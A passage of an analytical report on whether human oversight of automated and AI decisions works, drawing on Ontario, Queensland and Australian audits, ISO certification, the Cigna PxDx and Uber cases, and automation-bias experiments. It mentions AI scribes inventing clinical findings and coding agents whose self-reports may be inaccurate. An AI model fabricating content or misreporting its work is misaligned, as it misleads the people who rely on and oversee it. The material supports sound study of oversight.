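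The 60 per cent is a share of sites, and the share of visits could be quite different if most staff used a few well-known sites with better scores. A low score also shows only that data could leak. The ministry could see which sites staff visited and how much data they sent, but had no controls to stop them uploading health card details or vendor contracts by mistake. The audit therefore does not establish whether any such data left the government. The auditors' example of an actual breach is from an Ontario hospital, where in September 2024 an unapproved transcription tool that a former staff member had used recorded patients' personal information at a meeting and sent the notes to current and former staff.

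The government had approved only one generative AI website, Microsoft Copilot Chat, which keeps queries inside the government's secure environment if staff open it correctly. It accounted for about 6 per cent of use. The ministry tracked this figure but set no target for it and did not share it with the senior officials who could have questioned it.

The training course might have helped, since it covered Copilot Chat and warned against public AI tools. The auditors considered it comprehensive. But it was voluntary, and 1,800 people completed it in its first 19 months.

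### Approval and monitoring of AI systems

The ministry that wants a new AI system assesses its risks and fills in a workbook, then a steering committee endorses the project and a council of senior IT executives approves it. The last stage in the government's diagram is tracking after endorsement, but the ministry had not yet decided who should do this, how or when. Human oversight of a running system depends heavily on this tracking, yet the Auditor General of Ontario mentions the gap only in a note to the diagram, and none of the ten recommendations addresses it directly.

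The auditors looked more closely at the Document Verification Service, which will use facial recognition to confirm people's identity before they use online government services. The vendor tested it in 2022 on 214 people, a sample that the test report described as too small. A sample of that size would contain about eleven people from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population. Even if the system recognised all eleven, its true failure rate for that group could be as high as 24 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A second test, of whether the system could detect fake faces, covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry did not challenge either report and, at the time of the audit, had no plan to monitor the system for bias after launch.

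### How inaccurate note-taking tools won approval

AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the notes. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, ran a competition to approve vendors from which doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists could buy a scribe. It sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the notes that came back. Twenty vendors won approval, and all of them had submitted notes with errors:

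- 12 scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed;
- 9 made up information, such as a referral for therapy or a finding of "no masses";
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording, and 6 of these did so in both.

These vendors could still win because accuracy counted for only 4 per cent of the points.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for approved vendors |
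|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy, legal and bias controls | 130 | 25% | 89 |
| Security controls | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

Vendors needed 371 points, with no minimum for any criterion. A vendor with no points for accuracy, security or bias controls could still have scored 407, while one with no presence in Ontario would have needed full marks for everything else to reach 371.

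Supply Ontario defended its weights by saying that vendors also had to meet mandatory requirements in an earlier round. This defence is somewhat persuasive for privacy and security, which already carried about two-fifths of the points. It is less persuasive for accuracy, because vendors only had to declare in that round that their systems met requirements such as producing comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario also relied on declarations for security. All 20 vendors declared that they kept the necessary documents, but 11 submitted no outside audit report or security certificate, and five submitted no assessments of security threats and privacy risks.

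The tests do not show how often scribes make mistakes in practice. Every vendor received the same recordings, so a single unclear drug name could have caused errors in many vendors' notes, and the results do not mean that 60 per cent of real notes name the wrong drug. The results may also overstate the scribes' accuracy, because no evaluator watched the vendors produce the notes. Vendors signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

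### Do clinicians check the notes?

The main safeguard against these errors is the clinician, who should read and correct the draft. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, said practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). He also stressed that the errors occurred in testing, not in real use, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026).

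The audit offers little support for the first claim. OntarioMD, which helped Supply Ontario evaluate the scribes, had issued guidelines telling doctors to review the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The second claim is correct about the errors in the audit, but the auditors do not report examining notes from real consultations, so it is unclear how common similar errors are there. Shelley Spence, the Auditor General, told reporters that when she noticed her own doctor using a scribe, she asked the practice to make sure it was checking the notes.

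The auditors recommended that scribes require users to confirm they have reviewed each note. This would give the province a record of whether clinicians say they checked, but a busy doctor can click a button without reading. Even a careful reader may miss some errors. A doctor who reads the note soon after the appointment has a good chance of spotting the wrong drug, but may not notice that a remark about the patient's anxiety is missing, because nothing on the page looks wrong. The audit shows that there are serious errors for clinicians to catch, but it does not show how many they catch.

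### Recommendations and replies

The ministry agreed with all five recommendations the auditors made to it. Supply Ontario, which also received five, agreed with four and with part of the other.

| Recommendation | Reply |
|---|---|
| Block unsafe AI sites and ensure that all staff take the training | Agreed; the ministry says it has blocked high-risk sites |
| Set targets for Copilot Chat and report on its use monthly | Agreed; the ministry reports about 23,000 monthly users |
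| Block Copilot Chat in browsers that bypass its data protection | Agreed; the ministry is evaluating options |
| Check that vendors test on a representative sample | Agreed; the ministry reports more diverse testing of the identity system and an in-person alternative |
| Give security, privacy, bias and accuracy more weight, with minimum scores | Supply Ontario rejected the change in weights but accepted minimum scores |
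| Follow best practice on scribes and make clinicians confirm their review | Agreed; Supply Ontario will study whether confirmation is feasible |
| Obtain outside security reports every year and check their contents | Agreed; current scribe contracts now require annual reports |
| Require evidence of bias testing or do the testing itself | Agreed; vendors will have to provide results |
| Require live demonstrations | Agreed, but Supply Ontario promises only to "consider" them |
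| Fill the gaps in the AI strategy | Agreed; the ministry will add clear priorities, actions and regular reviews |

The auditors have not verified the ministry's progress and will report on it again after two years. If the figure of 23,000 is right, about four in ten staff now use Copilot Chat in a given month. Some of them may still use other sites.

### What a questionnaire would probably have missed

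A manager at the ministry could have scored well on the Irish survey by answering truthfully. The province has a formal AI directive, tracks the use of Copilot Chat, requires testing of new systems and documents projects in a workbook. These are four of the survey's five mechanisms, enough for a rating of "mature" oversight. The guidance that doctors should review their notes could count as the fifth.

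The auditors reached a less favourable conclusion because they looked at how these arrangements worked. A questionnaire might have recorded that a training course existed, but completion records showed that few people had taken it. A manager could have truthfully reported that the province tested scribes before approving them, without knowing that a vendor could fail the accuracy test completely and still pass. The vendor's test report on the identity system would also have counted as evidence of testing to anyone who had not read it. Other findings did not need an audit. For example, a manager would probably have known, and might have admitted, that the strategy had no budget of its own.

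### Queensland's cameras and Australia's tax office

Two Australian audits from 2025 also compared arrangements with practice. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* covers two systems at the state's transport department. One uses AI to check roadside photos for drivers holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt. In 2024 the AI made 208.4 million assessments, and staff at the company that runs the cameras reviewed 2.7 million of them. The staff referred 137,000 possible offences to the state revenue office. Two people there review each case, and the office issued 114,000 fines.

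These figures are stronger evidence of active human review than anything in the Ontario audit. The company's staff rejected about 95 per cent of the cases they reviewed, and the revenue office rejected about 17 per cent of those that remained, so reviewers were not simply approving whatever appeared on the screen. The first rate is high partly because the department wants people to check many doubtful photos while the AI improves. Neither rate shows what share of the wrong cases reviewers caught, because the auditors do not report how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong.

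Some relevant facts are not in the photos. At Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), the committee's chair, James Lister, described constituents who received seatbelt fines although they kept a doctor's letter in the glove box. Police officers had accepted such letters for years, until a new form apparently replaced them. A reviewer looking at a photo cannot ask the driver for an explanation, as an officer at the roadside can.

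The department's other system, QChat, is a chatbot for government staff. The department had a dashboard that showed how its staff used QChat but was not using the dashboard to monitor them. The Queensland Audit Office assessed how the department managed ethical risks and did not judge whether the systems were ethical.

The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) rated the tax office's arrangements "partly effective". Of the 43 AI models the tax office had built and was using in 2024, 74 per cent had no completed data ethics assessment, although its own framework required one. A panel it set up in November 2021 to deal with difficult ethical issues had not met by April 2024. The auditors found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for the 14 newest models.

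The auditors could check the tax office's answers against other records. In September 2024 the office told them that it had no uses of AI beyond those already listed, which is the answer a questionnaire would have recorded. A month later it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI to process 36 million documents, and in January 2025 it told the auditors about commercial AI software that was also missing from the list.

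The tax office had also stated publicly that people oversee all its uses of AI and that a human always makes decisions that affect taxpayers. Yet 13 of the 43 models included fully automated actions, and seven of those 13 automatically selected cases for compliance action. The auditors accept that no model makes a fully automated decision. The public statement can therefore be true if selecting someone for compliance action does not count as a decision, though the person selected might think it does.

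This audit of one agency cost about A$893,000, which helps explain why so much evidence on oversight comes from questionnaires. Even at that price, it was mainly an audit of governance. The Australian National Audit Office is still developing the skills to test more deeply how AI tools work in practice.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

A company can get outside confirmation of its AI governance without publishing an audit by seeking certification to ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard covers AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures that govern an organisation's use of AI. According to ISMS.online's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Explained*, the organisation must, among other things, assess how its AI systems could affect people and society, control its documents, audit itself and keep improving. A companion standard, described in iTeh Standards'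 *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these systems, so that those bodies work competently and consistently.

After a successful audit, the certification body BSI (2024) issues a certificate "confirming effective implementation" of the management system. The certificate does not mean that reviewers catch most errors. According to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, such standards focus mainly on organisational practices and processes, whereas the EU AI Act targets individual AI systems.

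The bank with the loan model could probably earn a certificate. It would assess the model's effects on applicants, write a review procedure and train its officers. Its internal auditors would confirm that the officers had completed all 2,000 reviews, and managers would correct any problems they found, such as late files. An outside auditor could find no fault with this process while the officers caught only a quarter of the wrong refusals. If the bank planted errors to measure the officers' catch rate, an auditor could check that it ran these tests and acted on the results, but the certificate would not state the rate.

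A certificate may also leave out the system that matters most. BSI notes that an organisation's scope defines which AI systems its management system includes, so the bank could certify its customer chatbot and exclude the loan model. Anyone relying on a certificate therefore needs to read its scope, but buyers can easily neglect such details. When Ontario bought AI scribes, the evaluators checked that any outside security reports that vendors supplied had arrived on time and whether they noted any exceptions, but not whether they covered the controls needed for AI risks.

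## Cigna and Uber: court cases on human review of automated decisions

A lawsuit can reveal more about human review than a survey or a certificate, because each side can demand the other's records and question its witnesses under oath. In California, patients are suing the health insurer Cigna over a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), alleging that its doctors signed denials of payment without reviewing the claims. In the Netherlands, drivers sued the ride-hailing company Uber for shutting them out of its app. Both companies replied that people had made the decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's reply in 2023, while the California court has yet to decide what Cigna's doctors did.

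### How PxDx works

A clinic that bills an insurer submits one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna's PxDx system checks whether the diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure justified. If it is, the system approves payment automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims, who can sign a denial because the procedure was not medically necessary. By then the patient has already had the procedure and may have to pay for it.

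The news organisation ProPublica investigated the system with The Capitol Forum and published the results in March 2023. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped develop PxDx, told the reporters that Cigna used to pay many cheap claims because reviewing them cost more than paying. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way cost up to a few hundred dollars. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its staff expected about 17,800 more denials a year and savings of $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. With savings that small, the denials would save money only if doctors spent very little time on them.

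### 300,000 denials in 100 hours

According to internal documents that ProPublica cites, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The total review time would be

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours,

or two and a half working weeks for one person. Three doctors accounted for about 264,000 of the denials. The busiest signed 121,000, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. If doctors had spent one minute on each of the 300,000 claims, they would have needed 5,000 hours, the full-time work of about 15 people for two months.

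A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. In their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), now before the court, the patients rely on the 1.2-second figure and allege that doctors signed denials in batches of hundreds or thousands.

Cigna disputes this account. In a public statement, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx speeds up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures and works through "software (not artificial intelligence or an algorithm)". On a web page about PxDx, Cigna also says that other health insurers use the same process. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm. Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary computing sense, though far simpler than most of what people now call AI. The label matters little for oversight, since a doctor can approve the output of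 a list as inattentively as the output of a neural network.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarised their case, Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. They said medical directors look at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. They argued that a doctor who relies on Cigna's policies can work efficiently because Cigna bases them on medical research.

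In its motion to dismiss, Cigna (2024) quoted ProPublica's article, which said that PxDx let the company cheaply identify claims "that it had a right to deny". This is a reasonable defence when a plan never covers a test for a certain diagnosis, because nothing in the patient's file could change the decision. The defence is weaker when coverage depends on the patient's condition, which a single diagnosis code may describe badly.

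### What the California court decided

In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case go forward in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At this stage, a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then give the plaintiffs a remedy. The order therefore does not establish that doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim.

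Six patients had brought three claims. Two of these were under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans.

| Claim | Ruling | Plaintiffs who could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denial of benefits (ERISA) | Dismissed, because nobody had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment | None |
| Breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to run a plan by its terms and in members' interests (ERISA) | Allowed | Dababneh, Rentsch, Abbas |
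| Unfair competition (California law) | Allowed | Dababneh, Abbas |

Randall Rentsch had waited too long to bring the California claim, since he had received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx.

The other three patients, Kisting-Leung, Thornhill and Bredlow, lacked standing to bring the two claims about PxDx because they had not suffered an injury that the court could trace to it. Judge Dale Drozd did consider evidence on this point. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter and that none of the three had received one. The patients suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of the system, but they offered no evidence. The court found no genuine dispute that PxDx had not processed their insurance claims. Half of the original plaintiffs had apparently been wrong about which process had denied them payment, which suggests that patients can tell little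 about review from the outside.

Cigna also argued that it had kept its promise that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, because its doctors operated the system. Drozd held that even if the plans gave Cigna wide discretion to interpret their terms, it could not read that promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". This ruling interpreted the plans, and whether the doctors only pushed the button remains an open question of fact.

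Drozd reasoned similarly about a California statute under which only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. If the allegations are true, the algorithm made the denials, and doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each could not even oversee it. He also observed that the statute prevents Californians from accepting a lower premium in exchange for letting anyone or anything else make that decision.

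Abbas has since left the case under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), filed in August 2026. Samantha Dababneh and Rentsch remain as plaintiffs, and only Dababneh still has a claim under California law. By the time both sides filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) later that month, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October for permission to sue on behalf of a class of patients, and that arguments over that request finish in March 2027. The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. The evidence on how Cigna's doctors worked may therefore not be heard at trial for another year, if ever, since many such cases settle.

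### Why Uber's reviewers did not count

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided the Uber case on 4 April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. The article gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Losing an account has such an effect on a driver who earns a living through the app.

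Uber replied that the decisions were not solely automated. It said that specialist staff in Kraków investigated the software's alerts, and that two of them had to agree before it deactivated a driver. The Amsterdam District Court had accepted this account in 2021. On paper, this is rather strong oversight, stricter than the single loan officer's review in the bank example.

The Court of Appeal wanted evidence of what those employees had contributed to the decisions about these drivers. Uber had not made clear the employees' qualifications and knowledge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers to hear their side before deactivating them. The court concluded that human involvement had been little more than symbolic, treated the decisions as automated, and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about how it had made the decisions.

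This was a finding, unlike the California court's remarks about 1.2 seconds, but it concerned what Uber had failed to show. Reviewers in Kraków may still have studied some of the files carefully. The judgment also did not depend on whether the drivers had cheated, because a decision can be correct even if no human has reviewed it properly.

The two courts applied different laws. The Dutch court asked whether a decision was solely automated, while the California court asked whether a qualified person had made it. But neither accepted a person's presence in the process as enough. An organisation that wants to prove its review is real therefore needs records of what reviewers did, and the two cases suggest five kinds.

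### Time per case and files opened

Review time is the easiest of these to collect, because most software records when a reviewer opens and closes a case. Very short times are strong evidence that no review took place, since a person reading at an ordinary speed gets through only about five words in 1.2 seconds. Long times are much weaker evidence that one did, because a file can stay open while the reviewer answers the phone.

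An average can also hide large differences. Suppose that doctors signed 299,000 denials at 0.2 seconds each and studied the other 1,000 for five minutes each. The average would still be 1.2 seconds, although 1,000 patients had received a proper review. An assessor should therefore ask for the distribution of times, with separate figures for easy and difficult cases. They should also check how the software times a batch, because a doctor might study a list of 50 claims before signing them all with one click.

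A log of the files reviewers opened helps to distinguish those who read a case from those who only signed off on it. ProPublica's sources said medical directors denied PxDx claims without opening the patient's file. Cigna called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors reject claims without examining them. Both statements could be true if doctors looked at the codes and the policy but not at the medical record. The log would show which documents they opened, but not whether those documents were enough for a sound decision.

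A reviewer who opens the file can also review it badly. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician, although the test had confirmed that he had a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, writing that his records did not show a previously documented deficiency. A patient having a first test could hardly meet that condition. An outside reviewer later found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

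### The override rate

The override rate is the share of a system's outputs that reviewers reject or change. It depends on the system as well as on the people. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change, then

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If reviewers never change a correct output, *f* is zero. In that case, a system that is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, with reviewers who catch every error, has an override rate of 1 per cent. A system that is wrong in 20 per cent of cases has the same override rate if its reviewers catch one error in twenty, perhaps because of automation bias.

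High override rates are also ambiguous, because they may mean only that the system sends reviewers many doubtful cases, as the Queensland cameras do. Reviewers who know that managers want to see overrides may also start to reject correct outputs, which raises *f* and harms people the system had treated correctly.

To interpret the override rate, an organisation needs a separate estimate of *e*, which it can get by asking independent experts to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answers. If the experts disagree with the system in 15 per cent of cases and the reviewers override 1 per cent, the reviewers are probably missing many of the system's errors. For PxDx, even the override rate is not public. Cigna's internal spreadsheet counted the cases each doctor handled, and former Cigna doctors said these were all denials. ProPublica could not establish how many claims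 PxDx approved or how many it sent to doctors.

### Reversals on appeal

An appeal brings in a second reviewer, and a reversal suggests that the first decision may have been wrong. Cigna's lawyers say that its medical directors can and would overturn a denial if the patient or clinic shows that the test was necessary. This protects people who appeal, but few may do so. Cigna estimated in one document that 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial, and the plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal denied claims. Van Terheyden spent months arguing about a bill of a few hundred dollars, but many patients would presumably rather pay.

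Appeals therefore reveal little about uncontested decisions. If 5 per cent of 300,000 patients appealed and half of them won, Cigna would reverse 7,500 denials. Even if reviewers decided every appeal correctly, the share of wrong denials could be from 2.5 to 97.5 per cent, because nobody would have re-examined the other 285,000. Cigna could narrow that range by sending a random sample of uncontested denials to the same reviewers.

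A denial may be reversed even if the first reviewer decided reasonably on the information available, for example when the clinic entered the wrong code and corrected it on appeal. A low reversal rate may mean only that the second reviewer defers to the first. Van Terheyden's denial would have looked sound from the internal appeal alone, but the external review overturned it. Organisations should therefore report internal and external reversals separately and record the reason for each.

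### Reviewers' authority

Uber's failure to describe its reviewers' qualifications shows why an organisation should be able to name the people who review decisions, describe their training, and document their power to reject the system's output without a manager's permission. The EU AI Act will require some of this from deployers of high-risk systems, who must ensure that their overseers have competence and authority.

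Such documents can also mislead, because working conditions may discourage people from using the powers they have. Cigna's medical directors are licensed doctors and, according to the company, could decline to approve a denial. But ProPublica reports that they also received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who opened every file would have looked slow. Assessors should therefore read the targets alongside the job description and ask for recent cases in which a reviewer overruled the system. They should also ask whether reviewers can contact the person affected, since a driver accused of fraud may have an innocent explanation that isn't in the data.

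## Experiments on whether human overseers catch AI errors

Company records can show how long reviewers spent on a case and what they changed, but rarely whether they were right. Experiments can measure this because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. In recent experiments, radiologists and programmers corrected fewer than half of an AI system's errors on average. In a larger experiment on hiring and lending, by contrast, professionals rejected almost half of the AI's strongest recommendations, but their decisions were no better as a result.

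### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran the hiring and lending experiment in Italy and Germany. In it, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose between applicants, and some of the professionals had advice from an AI system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

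The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they knew. In February 2023, 528 adults did a task representing job performance, in which they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To represent behaviour as a borrower, each also received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points, and decided how much to repay.

The researchers used these data to train two kinds of model. The "generic" AI used age, education, income, gender, nationality and an interview score, which came from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

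That summer, each professional chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 were given the fair AI and 477 were given the generic AI. The AI gave every applicant an overall grade and showed how each characteristic had affected it. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed, so participants had a reason to use good advice.

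Most participants made little use of the AI's recommendations. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose the higher-rated one only about 55 per cent of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, and they would have earned more by always accepting the recommendation.

| Average result of the chosen applicant | No AI | Generic AI: participants' choices | Generic AI: its recommendations | Fair AI: participants' choices | Fair AI: its recommendations |
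|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending (points repaid) | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring (correct sums) | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Participants without AI did no better than random selection. This limits what the experiment can show about oversight in general, since people who can't judge applicants have little chance of telling good advice from bad. The AI's advantage might also shrink with new applicants, because the researchers kept no separate data to test the models on.

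The generic AI's bias still affected the outcome. Participants who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. The generic AI pushed choices towards men and Germans and made Italian applicants less likely to succeed. The size of the gender effect is less clear. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a switch to discrimination against women, whereas the detailed analysis in the JRC report describes less discrimination against men overall and a switch among male participants.

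Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow automated advice, rather than automation bias. However, indifferent participants would have produced much the same figures. Participants came from business survey panels, earned about €4 to €6 on average, and could not find out whether the AI was any good.

Participants also had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it. Users of the two systems rated them equally fair, even though the researchers had told each user which kind of system they had. This is another reason to distrust surveys that ask managers how well their organisation oversees AI.

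### What the interviews added

The researchers then interviewed 13 participants and asked them to think aloud while choosing between applicants. The reasons they gave for rejecting advice were mostly about what an AI cannot observe. They believed they were better at judging individual cases and doubted that software could assess an interview. One said a rule at work let staff depart from the AI's risk assessment if they had spoken to the customer and could justify their view.

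Their reasons for accepting biased advice had more to do with their employer. Interviewees saw themselves as representing the company and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on how decisions had turned out.

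The interviews suggest that an overseer can notice a bias and let it pass because it seems to suit the organisation. In the Dagstuhl report's terms, such a person has the information and the power to intervene but lacks the fitting intentions. However, interviews with thirteen volunteers cannot explain the choices of 1,411 people, particularly when the experiment found self-reports so unreliable.

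### Planted errors in mammography

An earlier experiment is the standard example of automation bias among professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for every mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

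| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect a catch rate, and it averages about 27 per cent across all 27 readers. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2 out of 10, so they unsurprisingly deferred to it.

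These percentages do not apply directly to a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated. The researchers also chose its error rate, 12 in 40. Every image came with a suggestion, so the drop from 80 to 20 per cent combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a smaller experiment, published in July 2026, by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers assessed 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For the cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the tool. They had the skill to find many of these cancers but used it less when the screen showed no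 warning.

False alarms did less damage. Readers were right on 39 per cent of the healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked, compared with 21 per cent when they read those cases without it. The tool displayed a suspicion score with each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. Experience may also matter. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment with nine readers of brain scans, false alarms cut the share of cases that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30. The share for very experienced readers stayed at 19 of 30.

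### Checking the work of AI agents

Someone who checks an AI agent has to assess finished work instead of a single suggestion. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks and a coding agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and in the remaining two it had a "silent" defect that the check missed. The researchers had told all participants that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

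Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Python beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Fix rates varied even more between defects, from 8 to 75 per cent.

Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so some of this gain may have come from practice. A visible failure seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Eleven cases, from six people, are too few to establish how quickly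 vigilance fades.

Supervising agents can still be worthwhile. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people who supervised agents on web pages with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising the agent. However, they focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page.

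### What makes automation bias worse

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as the radiologists did when they accepted a wrong category. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as happened with the unmarked cancers. Having people review only the cases an AI flags guards against commission errors at best.

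Rare errors make both kinds more likely. If a loan model is wrong in one file out of 200, an officer who reads 50 files a day finds nothing wrong on most days and comes to see checking as a waste of time. One of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Improving an AI system can therefore lower the share of its errors that overseers catch, although the total number of errors that get through may still fall.

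Time pressure has a similar effect, because accepting an output is nearly always quicker than correcting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewing an AI's suggestions corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. In the coding experiment, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Fixing a defect itself takes time, so this difference is weaker evidence than it looks.

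Banks rarely find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan, and a radiologist may not learn of a missed cancer for years. Without such feedback, overseers cannot tell whether they trust the AI too much or too little.

Overseers also need information that does not come from the AI. For example, a loan officer who can call an applicant's employer is more likely to discover that the model misread a salary. In the JRC experiment, the AI used only facts that participants could already see, so the AI and the participants could differ only in how they weighed those facts. Users of agents are often worse off. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that they must either rely on the agent's own report, which may be inaccurate, or read the record of its actions.

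Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that all the studies it reviewed that found no such bias used experts on tasks from their own field, while several that found it used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. However, the mammography results show that expertise does not fully prevent the bias.

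### Can an oversight requirement do harm?

Ben Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring human oversight can do harm. He reviewed 41 policy documents and found little evidence that people can provide the protection such policies promise. The requirement then gives officials and the public a false sense of security, and agencies adopt algorithms they should have improved or rejected. It also shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to the employee who was supposed to watch it. For example, after Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, even though by his own account the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

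Green also argues that oversight is harder than the job it replaces, because organisations adopt algorithms that outperform their staff and then ask the same staff to find the mistakes. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives an example in which an AI diagnoses 90 per cent of patients correctly and doctors diagnose 80 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, then out of 100 patients the doctor will be right and the AI wrong in 8 cases (0.8 × 0.1 × 100), and the AI will be right and the doctor wrong in 18 (0.9 × 0.2 × 100). A doctor who overrode the AI at every disagreement would correct 8 errors and introduce 18, so to be useful the doctor has to judge when to override it.

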